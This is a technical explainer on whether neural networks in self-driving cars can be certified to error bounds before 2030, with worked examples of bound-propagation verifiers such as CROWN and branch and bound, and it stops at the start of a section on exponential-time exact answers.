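# Can neural networks in autonomous driving be certified to reliable error bounds before 2030?

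## What a certified error bound would mean for a self-driving car

A self-driving car uses computers to steer, brake and accelerate for part or all of a journey, based on data from cameras and often from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Much of the software that interprets this data consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers fit these numbers to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand. The networks do well on average, but their individual mistakes are hard to predict, which is why there is interest in an *error bound*, a stated limit on how far a network's output can be from the correct or reference value, over stated inputs or with a stated probability. The *certificate* is the proof or statistical argument that supports this limit.

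### What the networks do

For about two decades, developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Perception software finds objects in the sensor data, classifies them and estimates their positions and speeds, while a localisation layer works out where the car is on a map. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning software then picks a path, and control software turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. For example, the software might draw a box around a cyclist in a camera image and label it "bicycle", estimate that she is 40 m away, forecast that she will keep to the right, plan to pass her with more room, and turn the wheel slightly.

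An *end-to-end* network replaces the chain. It takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration, and engineers train the whole network at once. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced the whole stack and thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "increasingly overloaded" because many systems called end-to-end keep a good deal of internal structure. They count as end-to-end because developers train the parts together around the final driving behaviour.

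Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has built a hybrid of this sort. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, a second that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that forecasts other road users' movements and generates the car's own path. These models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and do the driving. Another onboard layer checks every path the students propose. Engineers call this layer a *runtime monitor*, a component, normally simpler than the network, that checks the network's output during driving and can override it. Waymo's monitor is itself partly learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company wants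 this backstop because it is hard to understand how a pure pixels-to-steering network reaches its decisions. NVIDIA likewise runs a classical safety stack beside the end-to-end network in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

The system's design affects which errors can be bounded. A modular or hybrid system computes intermediate quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, that an engineer can compare with their true values. A pure end-to-end network outputs only steering and acceleration, and on most stretches of road several steering angles would be fine, so a bound has to be defined relative to a chosen reference angle. A car on the road also operates in a *closed loop*, meaning that its outputs affect its later inputs, so a steering error in one frame changes the camera image in the next.

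### Wrong numbers, wrong labels, missed objects

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides *sensing* errors into four types. The system can miss an object, detect a "ghost" that is not there, get a position or speed wrong, or misinterpret something, such as the colour of a traffic light.

Among perception errors, only errors in position or speed have an obvious size. If the car ahead is 40 m away and the network outputs 42 m, the error is 2 m. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) defines this error as $\Delta x = \hat{x} - x$, the estimated state minus the true one. A bound is then a number that $|\Delta x|$ never exceeds. Labels can't be subtracted this way, and whether confusing a pedestrian with a bicycle is worse than mistaking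 a pedestrian for a plastic bag depends on what the planning software does with each label. When the network misses an object, there is no estimate to subtract from. Developers can still limit how often wrong labels and missed objects occur, or prove that a label stays the same over some set of images.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much can hang on a label. A test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Investigators at the NTSB, the US government's transport-accident board, reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's logs. Radar first picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact. From then on her label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never became "pedestrian". At each change the software dropped its record of her earlier positions, so its forecasts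 had her standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. Only 1.2 seconds before impact did the forecast put her fully in the vehicle's path. A tight limit on position error would have done little here, since the bad forecasts came from the labels and from the rule about discarding history. (The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, to monitor the road and the system.)

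The Mobileye paper offers a way to put unlike mistakes on one scale, which is to measure them by their consequences. Let $s$ be the true situation, $\hat{s}(x)$ the system's estimate of it from raw sensor data $x$, $\pi$ the rule that picks an action, and $Q(s,a)$ a score for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The sensing system is good enough if

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}(x))) \ge Q(s,\pi(s)) - \epsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

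With probability at least $1-\delta$, the action the car chooses from its estimate scores at most $\epsilon$ worse than the action it would have chosen if it had known the truth. The bound now depends on the planner and the scoring function, so a developer who changes either has to start again. The paper uses this measure only for ride comfort. For safety, it returns to yes-or-no errors. A "miss" is a dangerous situation that the system treats as harmless, and a "ghost" is a harmless one that it treats as dangerous. A ghost can make the car brake hard for no reason with another car close behind.

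### What people mean by "certified"

To many computer scientists, "certified" means that there is a proof. A *verifier* is software that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a required property, and tries to prove or disprove that the property holds for every input in the set. A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false property, and *complete* if it settles every query given enough time. Most verifiers use *bound propagation*, which computes limits on the output by passing the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer. For driving, the input set is usually a *disturbance set*, a mathematical description of images altered by shifted pixel values, fog, darkness or camera movement. The proof holds for every image in that set but doesn't cover images outside it.

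Statisticians instead certify a network by collecting cases with known answers, counting its errors and inferring a limit on how often errors will occur in future. A common form of certificate attaches a range to each estimate, such as 38 to 43 m, and guarantees its *coverage*, the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. Coverage of 99% allows one failure in a hundred, and the guarantee holds only while future driving resembles the driving in the sample.

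Finally, a carmaker's lawyers use "certification" to mean permission from an authority. In some countries this is *type approval*, which a government authority must grant before a vehicle type can be sold. Elsewhere, an authority may look at a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An authority can give this permission without a proof or a statistical bound, so it is better to call it an approval and keep "certificate" for the argument behind an error bound. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) make the same distinction in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, where they write that the certificates from their proofs about simulated steering networks "do not approve a vehicle for road use".

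### Bounds that are true and useless

An error bound becomes useful to a self-driving car when every value inside it calls for the same action, or when the car can act on the worst value and still get along the road. A proof that the obstacle ahead is between 0 and 200 m away can be correct and still meet neither condition. A car that is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and brakes at a firm 3 m/s² needs 150 m to stop, so it doesn't need to brake yet for an obstacle at 200 m, but it can't stop in time for one at 20 m. If its planner always assumed the worst value, 0 m, the car would never move.

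Verifiers can produce ranges like this even when the software has no faults. A sound method can overstate the range of possible outputs but must never understate it, so a network whose worst real error is 1 m can have a proven limit of 50 m.

Even a narrow error bound can fail to ensure safety if it is expressed as a percentage of distance. The Mobileye paper gives the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s whose sensing system misplaces a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead by 5 m. The relative error is 5/150, or about 3.3%. But if the error is sideways, the system places the stopped vehicle at the side of the road instead of in the car's lane, and the car fails to begin the hard braking it needs. The paper therefore proposes measuring sideways position in lane widths.

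A bound on how far fog or darkness can shift a network's output does not show that the output is accurate. A verifier could easily prove that neither affects a network that outputs "40 m" for every image, but that network would be useless. Wang and colleagues therefore split the error into a part caused by disturbing the input and a part caused by the network's own inaccuracy on a clean input. Their method bounds the first part and assumes the second is zero; they consider a bound on the second very challenging to derive in general. Ghalan and colleagues also measure against the network's own output in clear conditions, so they mark their clear-weather certificates as true but not informative. A research project listed on CPS-VO, an online hub for work on computer-controlled physical systems, starts from the same gap: engineers can analyse how a wrong estimate affects a control loop, but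 they know less about how to characterise the errors that networks make.

### Claims A to E

Whether anyone can certify these networks before 2030, a little over three years from now, depends on which of five claims the certificate covers.

Claim A is a proven bound for small pixel changes around chosen images. For example, a developer might prove for a thousand road photographs that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% never changes the estimated distance to the car ahead by more than 1 m. A published proof from a sound verifier would satisfy the claim, provided the network does a driving task and the developer chose the photographs before running the verifier. Otherwise, the developer could report only the photographs for which the proof succeeded. The network can be any size.

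Claim B is much larger. It is a proven bound for a production-size driving network under physical disturbances across a stated *operational design domain* (ODD). An ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Uber's ODD in Tempe, for instance, covered mapped urban and rural routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. A certificate for claim B might guarantee that the estimated distance to a vehicle in the same lane within 100 m is never off by more than 5 m on divided highways at up to 110 km/h, in fog with at least 150 m of visibility and with the camera misaligned by up to half a degree.

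Claim C is a statistical bound, with stated confidence, on how often a production system makes safety-relevant perception errors in a stated ODD, not a guarantee that it never makes them. An example would be 99% confidence that on a named city's streets, below 50 km/h, the system overlooks a pedestrian in its path for more than half a second at most once in a million hours.

Claims B and C must meet the same four requirements, each of which rules out a trivial success. First, the network must be one that drives on public roads, with the weights it actually uses, and not a small stand-in built to suit the verifier. In Waymo's case that would be a student model in the car, and since Waymo keeps retraining, the certificate would have to name a version. The largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has 101,888 neurons, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an open research model for driving, has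 10 billion parameters according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. Neurons and parameters are different units, and a research model is not necessarily what a car runs, but the two figures give a rough sense of the gap. Second, the developer must publish the ODD so that others can tell whether particular conditions, such as a foggy morning, fall inside it. Third, someone independent must check the result, which requires access to the weights for claim B and to the data for claim C. Fourth, the bound must be tight enough that a car acting on its worst-case value could still brake or steer in time, without stopping unnecessarily.

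"Safety-relevant" in claim C has to be defined carefully. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that failing to recognise an object 50 m off the side of the road should not count as a failure, because recognising it would not have changed what the car did. That seems right, and it reduces the number of errors to count. But it also lets a developer exclude inconvenient errors, so the definition has to be fixed before the counting begins. It is less settled how rare the remaining errors must be. The Mobileye paper aims for a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour for an accident that the car causes through a hardware, software or sensing failure. For somebody who drives 300 hours a year, that is one such accident about every 3.3 million years on average. Claim C does not require that figure, but a limit of one overlooked pedestrian an hour would be as useless as a bound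 that places an obstacle somewhere between 0 and 200 m away.

Claim D is a statistical bound on the whole vehicle's rate of serious crashes, for example 95% confidence that a robotaxi service in Phoenix has fewer than one serious-injury crash per 20 million miles. Published crash and mileage data would meet it if outsiders could recompute the bound from them. Waymo offered evidence of this type in 2025, when it stated that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Such evidence does not bound any network's error, because a flawed network may not cause a crash. A monitor may catch a bad output, another driver may swerve, or the car may never meet a pedestrian whom the network would have missed. Conversely, a car whose network has a good certificate may still crash because its planner is poor.

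Claim E is that a regulator will grant an approval that relies on evidence for claim B or claim C. One public decision by the end of 2029 would be enough, such as a type approval for a motorway system in which the authority cites a proven limit on distance error in fog as one of its grounds. An approval based only on track tests, mileage or an audit of the company's procedures would not count, even if it was well founded. Claim E could fail even if B and C both came true, if no authority ever asked for that kind of evidence.

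## How a verifier computes a limit on a network's output

Proving either claim A or claim B requires a verifier, because even a small set contains too many images to test one by one. Bound propagation, the method behind most verifiers, can be done by hand on a network with two neurons.

### What the verifier is asked to prove

A neural network alternates between two steps. First it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, usually with a constant. Then it passes each sum $z$ through an *activation function*, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A sum and its ReLU make a *neuron*. Without the ReLUs, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and simple arithmetic would give its largest and smallest values.

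A verifier is given a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in the set, which together are called a *verification query*. The property might be that the estimated distance to the car ahead stays between 38 and 42 m. If the network outputs a label, it picks the one with the highest score, so the property has to compare scores. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's answer from "red light" to "green light". To rule out this mistake, the verifier has to prove that the "red" score minus the "green" score stays above zero for every image in the set.

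A verifier refutes a property by producing an input that violates it (a *counterexample*). If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown". Many papers phrase the query as a search for a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" in their tables means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

### Two neurons by hand

Take the network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le 1 .$$

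Here $x$ could be the change in one pixel's brightness. The output is 0 up to $x=-0.5$, rises steadily to 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays there, so its true range is $[0,1]$. The verifier isn't given this range and has to work it out from the weights. The two sums are $z_1=x+0.5$ and $z_2=x-0.5$.

*Interval arithmetic*, the simplest form of bound propagation, replaces every number with a range:

$$z_1\in[-0.5,\,1.5],\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)\in[0,\,1.5],$$
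$$z_2\in[-1.5,\,0.5],\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\in[0,\,0.5].$$

The largest possible difference is $1.5-0$ and the smallest is $0-0.5$, which gives $y\in[-0.5,1.5]$. This bound is sound, since $y$ never leaves that range, but it is twice as wide as the true range. For $y$ to reach 1.5, the first neuron would need $x=1$ while the second needed $x\le 0.5$. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it bounds each neuron separately, without requiring $x$ to be the same for both.

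A better method keeps $x$ in the calculation by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. If $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. A neuron whose sum never changes sign needs no such lines, because its ReLU equals $z$ if $l\ge 0$ and 0 if $u\le 0$. Researchers call such a neuron *stable* and the others *unstable*. Both neurons here are unstable, and putting in their values of $l$ and $u$ gives

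$$\alpha_1(x+0.5)\le \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)\le 0.75x+0.75,$$
$$\alpha_2(x-0.5)\le \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\le 0.25x+0.25.$$

For an upper limit on $y$, take the upper line of the first neuron and subtract the lower line of the second:

$$y\le(0.75-\alpha_2)\,x+0.75+0.5\,\alpha_2 .$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in $x$, so its maximum lies at one end of $[-1,1]$. With $\alpha_2=0$ or $\alpha_2=1$ that maximum is 1.5, no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha_2=0.75$ the $x$ term vanishes and the limit is $0.75+0.375=1.125$, the best that any slope can give. The lower limit works the same way, with the lines swapped:

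$$y\ge(\alpha_1-0.25)\,x+0.5\,\alpha_1-0.25 .$$

The best slope is $\alpha_1=0.25$, which gives a lower bound of $-0.125$. The verifier has now proved that $y\in[-0.125,1.125]$. The remaining slack comes from the gap between each ReLU and its upper line, and adjusting the slopes can't close that gap.

Splitting the input range in two can do this. On the left half, $x\in[-1,0]$, the second sum lies in $[-1.5,-0.5]$, so the second neuron is stable and outputs 0. The first sum lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$, so the first neuron's upper line is now $0.5x+0.5$, which is at most 0.5. With $\alpha_1=0$, its lower line is 0. Therefore $y\in[0,0.5]$.

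On the right half, $x\in[0,1]$, the first neuron is stable and outputs exactly $x+0.5$. The second neuron's sum lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$, so its output is bounded above by the line $0.5x$ and below by the line $\alpha_2(x-0.5)$. Setting $\alpha_2=1$ in the lower line gives $y\le(x+0.5)-(x-0.5)=1$, and the upper line gives $y\ge(x+0.5)-0.5x=0.5x+0.5\ge 0.5$, so $y\in[0.5,1]$. Together, the two halves give $[0,1]$, which is the network's exact output range.

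These limits determine which queries the verifier can settle. The optimised lines are enough to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.2, but the verifier has to make the cut to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.05. The input $x=0.6$ gives $y=1$, which is a counterexample to $y\le 0.9$.

### The same steps in a large network

In a network with many layers, the verifier applies the lines starting at the output and working back towards the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes this procedure, called CROWN. It computes a lower limit on an output $f(x)$ as follows.

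1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace every ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Each line is a multiple of some $z$ plus a constant, and each $z$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLUs. Substitute these sums and collect the terms, which produces a new set of weights.
4. Repeat until only the input is left, so that $f(x)\ge a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n+b$.
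5. Put in the lower end of each input's range where its coefficient $a_i$ is positive, and the upper end where it is negative.

For an upper limit, swap the lines in step 2 and the ends in step 5. The two-neuron calculation is the one-layer case.

The verifier needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It computes them layer by layer, starting at the first and treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed for one backward pass to that needed for a gradient, which training calculates at every step.

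An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines around each ReLU to be parallel. In the example, this gives $\alpha_1=0.75$, $\alpha_2=0.25$ and a result of $[-0.375,1.375]$. CROWN lets the slopes differ and also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the size of input change they could certify by up to 26%. They still picked the slopes by a rule of thumb.

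α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), instead treats every slope as an adjustable number and tunes all of them by gradient steps, much as an engineer trains a network. Because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, the verifier can stop tuning at any point and still have a valid result. In the example, tuning would arrive at 0.25 and 0.75. Earlier verifiers relied on linear-programming solvers, which are general tools for optimising under linear constraints. If $l$ and $u$ are held fixed, the best slopes give the same limit as such a solver. α-CROWN can give a tighter limit because it also tunes the slopes used to compute $l$ and $u$. It runs well on graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues report that their whole verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic one built on linear programming.

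### Branch and bound

Cutting the range of $x$ in half was a small case of *branch and bound*. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled pieces of the input set. It takes a piece, computes limits on the output over that piece, and crosses it off if they prove the property. Otherwise it cuts the piece in two and puts both parts back on the list. Once the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the verifier built from these methods, first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and starts cutting only if neither settles the question. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. It can choose to cut the input with the largest $|a_i|(u_i-\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of that input's range, because that input contributes most to the spread of the bound.

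Cutting input ranges works when there are few inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than a car camera's, has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split neurons instead. They choose an unstable neuron and consider two cases, one in which its sum is at least zero (*active*) and one in which it is negative (*inactive*). In each case the neuron's ReLU is linear and needs no enclosing lines.

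Suppose the verifier splits the second neuron of the example. In the active case $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is exactly $x-0.5$, so

$$y\le 0.75x+0.75-(x-0.5)=1.25-0.25x .$$

Over $[-1,1]$ this reaches 1.5, at $x=-1$, which is worse than the 1.125 from before the split. But $x=-1$ doesn't belong to this case, which requires $x\ge 0.5$. The method in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) brings that requirement into the bound by adding it with a multiplier $\beta\ge 0$:

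$$y\le 1.25-0.25x+\beta\,(x-0.5).$$

The added term is zero or positive for every input in the active case, so the inequality still holds. Choosing $\beta=0.25$ cancels the $x$ terms and gives 1.125. In the inactive case, where $x<0.5$, the bound is $0.75x+0.75+\beta(0.5-x)$, and $\beta=0.75$ again gives 1.125. The split makes the lower limit exact, at 0, but leaves the upper limit unchanged at 1.125. β-CROWN is faster than linear programming. It tunes the multipliers along with the slopes, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how a graphics processor can then evaluate thousands of cases in one batch of matrix multiplications.

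With $n$ unstable neurons there can be up to $2^n$ cases. Each case fixes every ReLU and makes the network linear, but Xu and colleagues found that going through all the cases can still leave a query unsettled if bound propagation ignores the requirements that define each case. Suppose the first neuron in the example is inactive and the second is active. This would require $x<-0.5$ and $x\ge 0.5$ at once, which no input satisfies. Bound propagation that ignores these requirements still computes $y=0.5-x$ over all of $[-1,1]$ and returns $[-0.5,1.5]$. With no neurons left to split, the verifier would be stuck on a case that contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore use linear programming to check for such contradictions, but only when needed.

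### Clipping and lookahead

The upper limit stayed at 1.125 after the neuron split because $l$ and $u$ for the first neuron still came from the full range of $x$. Recomputing them in every case would fix that, but takes too much computation in a large network. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs less. In the active case, the requirement $x\ge 0.5$ *clips* the input range to $[0.5,1]$. The first sum then lies in $[1,1.5]$, so the first neuron is stable and $y=(x+0.5)-(x-0.5)=1$. In the inactive case, the range shrinks to $[-1,0.5]$ and the first neuron's upper line becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)$, which is at most 1. The upper limit is therefore 1 in both cases, which is the exact maximum of $y$.

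With many inputs, each neuron split gives a linear inequality that involves all of them. *Relaxed clipping* uses this inequality to trim the range of each input separately, with a formula that takes one step per input. It then updates the limits of the hidden neurons from lines that the verifier has already stored. Zhou and colleagues report that this update takes 0.3 seconds per case in a network with three hidden layers, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. *Complete clipping* computes the limits of selected hidden neurons directly under the inequalities, which takes longer but gives tighter limits.

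On a benchmark of stability proofs for neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, the largest reported cut at 96%. Running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each case took more work. On another benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time, and relaxed clipping was the better choice. For one drone controller, complete clipping finished the proof in about 29 hours, whereas α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. With classifiers for small colour photographs, adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126, out of at most 168. Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2025 competition.

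Other recent work improves the choice of which neuron to split. A poor choice near the start wastes a lot of computation, because every later case inherits it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that tries out splits before choosing one. It shortlists 10 or 15 neurons, simulates splitting each of them and then a further neuron, and scores the result. One of the scores is $ab/(a+b+1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of other neurons that become stable in the two cases. A split that stabilises five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores only 0.8, because the second case remains almost as hard as before. The simulation is slow, so the verifier uses it only for the first few splits.

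Davis and colleagues report that a new method solved up to 57% more instances. The 57% gain, from 30 to 47 of 235 instances, was on one benchmark with one of two splitting rules in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. On the other Marabou benchmarks, the change ranged from three fewer solved instances to twelve more. In α,β-CROWN, which already looked one split ahead, the new method solved one extra instance on two of the six benchmarks. It was 15 to 24% faster on average on queries that needed branch and bound.

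Verifiers can also save work by reusing what they have already ruled out. If no input in a set makes neuron 7 active and neuron 12 inactive, then no input in any subset does either. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store these impossible combinations and reuse them across related queries about the same network, such as those used to find the largest pixel change it can tolerate. This made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times faster. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) shows how to use simulated splits to derive facts about which neurons must be active or inactive. With these facts, Marabou and another verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved up to 34% more instances.

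For claim A, gains of this size let a developer prove the bound for more photographs in the same time. But they are small compared with the difference in size between the networks researchers verify and those that drive cars, so they can't support claim B on their own.

### Exact solvers and set-based methods

Before branch and bound on graphics processors, verifiers handed the whole network to a general-purpose solver. *Mixed-integer programming* gives each unstable neuron a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1. For the first neuron of the example, with output $v$, the constraints are

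$$v\ge 0,\quad v\ge x+0.5,\quad v\le 1.5\,\delta,\quad v\le x+0.5+0.5\,(1-\delta).$$

The constraints force $v=x+0.5$ when $\delta=1$ and $v=0$ when $\delta=0$. This encoding is exact, so the solver finds the true maximum of $y$ if it finishes. *SMT solving* (satisfiability modulo theories) combines logic with arithmetic to look for a counterexample. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that Reluplex, an early SMT verifier, lets some ReLU equations fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron only if the repairs keep failing. Zhang and colleagues noted that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with just 300 neurons.

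*Reachability* methods pass a geometric shape through the network, layer by layer. A *zonotope* describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range over $[-1,1]$. The shared variables record when two neurons depend on the same input. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover its approximation error. In the example, with the usual parallel lines around each ReLU, a zonotope gives the same $[-0.375,1.375]$ as Fast-Lin. A *star set* also allows linear constraints between the variables, so it can be split exactly where a ReLU bends. An exact star-set analysis of the example would divide $[-1,1]$ at $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and compute the output on each of the three pieces.

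| Method | Limits in the example | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.5, 1.5] | Sound, often very loose | One pass through the network |
| Zonotopes | [−0.375, 1.375] | Sound, may return "unknown" | One extra variable per unstable neuron |
| Lines with optimised slopes | [−0.125, 1.125] | Sound, may return "unknown" | Repeated passes to tune the slopes |
| Optimised lines with branch and bound | [0, 1] | Sound; complete if it checks for contradictions | Up to $2^n$ cases for $n$ unstable neurons |
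| Mixed-integer programming, SMT solving | [0, 1] | Sound and complete | Exponential time in the worst case, with slower steps |
| Exact star sets | [0, 1] | Sound and complete; can return every violating input | Number of sets can double at each unstable neuron |

Current tools mix these methods. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and NNV starts with loose star sets and moves to exact ones only if necessary. For networks too large for either, NNV can use a statistical method instead, but this doesn't give a proof. Another tool, PyRAT, accounts for computer rounding. The hand calculation above used exact fractions, but a computer rounds at every step, and a verifier that doesn't account for this could report a limit that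 is very slightly too tight.

### What the interval says about errors

The interval $[-0.125,1.125]$ alone doesn't show how much wider it is than the network's true output range. Searching for inputs that produce high outputs gives a lower limit on the true maximum. For example, $x=0.6$ gives $y=1$, so the true maximum lies between 1 and 1.125. If the gap between these limits is small, a better verifier could lower the upper limit only slightly.

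A limit on the output is also not yet a limit on the error, as with the network that outputs "40 m" for every image. Suppose that the correct answer for input $x$ is $t(x)=(x+1)/2$. It runs from 0 to 1, exactly like the network's output, so the two ranges alone would allow an error as large as 1. To bound the error, the verifier has to subtract $t(x)$ inside the calculation. With optimised slopes of 0.75 and 0.25, the lines from the first pass give

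$$-0.375\;\le\; y-t(x)\;\le\; 0.375 ,$$

and after a cut at $x=0$ the limits tighten to $\pm 0.25$, the true worst error. Bounding the error takes no new algorithm, only a formula for the correct answer at every input.

Nobody has that formula for photographs. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that in a typical query only the original image at the centre of the set has a label. A developer can establish claim A by adding the network's error on that image to the bound, provided the altered images all show the same scene and therefore have the same true distance.

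Claim B covers roads that no one has photographed, so the correct answer has to come from a model of how scenes produce images. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* does this for a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from an image of the road. Both quantities are part of the scene's state, so if an engineer can compute which images each state produces, the correct answer for each image is known and the verifier can bound the true error. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the hand-built scene model with a second neural network, a *decoder*, which generates an image from a few numbers such as the distance to a line. The verifier then analyzes the decoder and the perception network together, and a failed proof generally yields the exact image on which the perception network goes wrong. The guarantee holds only for images that the decoder can generate,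 so it doesn't cover worn lane markings if the decoder never generates them.

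## Why tight bounds are hard to get for large networks

One cut was enough to find the exact range of a network with two neurons. With millions of neurons, verifiers often run out of time or return a range that is far too wide. Some of the reasons apply to any possible method, and others only to the methods researchers use today. This distinction affects whether anyone could prove claim B by the end of 2029.

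### What approximation theory promises

In the late 1980s, mathematicians began to prove *universal approximation theorems*. A typical one concerns a continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For every tolerance $\epsilon>0$, there is a network $g$ with one hidden layer such that

$$|f(x)-g(x)|<\epsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the set.}$$

This theorem guarantees only that a good network exists. It doesn't apply to the weights that training actually reaches, so it doesn't provide the bound that claim B needs. It also assumes that the input determines the correct answer, which isn't always true of a photograph. A car at 40 m and a one-tenth scale model at 4 m can produce almost the same pixels.

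Later results relate the error to the size of the network. If $f$ has $d$ inputs and its derivatives up to order $s$ are bounded, the worst-case error of standard approximation methods with $n$ parameters shrinks roughly as $n^{-s/d}$. For $s=1$, halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as many parameters. That is 32 times as many for a function of five inputs. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the factor has 925 digits. Very deep ReLU networks can at best double the exponent, which still leaves far too many parameters to be practical.

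However, this rate describes the hardest function in the class. Road photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and the distance to the car ahead depends on relatively few features of the picture. Driving networks work as well as they do because their task is much easier than the worst case. The theory therefore allows for an accurate network of practical size, but it rules out a general guarantee based only on smoothness and the number of parameters.

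### Between the samples

Testing on more photographs can't fill the gap by itself. Consider three extra neurons that add the following term to a network's output:

$$b(x)=\frac{h}{\delta}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a+\delta)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-\delta)\Big].$$

The term is zero except between $a-\delta$ and $a+\delta$, where it rises to a spike of height $h$. If no test input falls in that interval, the spike does not change the network's test results, even if $h$ is 100 m.

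To exclude such spikes, an engineer needs an assumption about how fast the functions can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Suppose the network has constant $L_g$, the correct answer has constant $L_f$, and the network's error at a tested input is $e$. At any input within distance $r$ of it, the error is then at most

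$$e+(L_g+L_f)\,r .$$

If $e$ is 1 m, both constants are 20 m per unit of input and $r$ is 0.05, the error can't exceed 3 m. But every possible input has to be within $r$ of a tested one. If each of the $d$ input values runs from 0 to 1 and $r$ is the largest change in any one value, this takes $10^d$ samples. Five input values need 100,000 samples, which a simulator could produce overnight. A 32 × 32 colour image needs $10^{3072}$.

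A verifier avoids half of this problem because analyzing the network's weights lets it detect a spike without testing an input inside it. But claim B still depends on a scene model to give the correct answers for images between the labelled photographs.

### Exact answers can take exponential time

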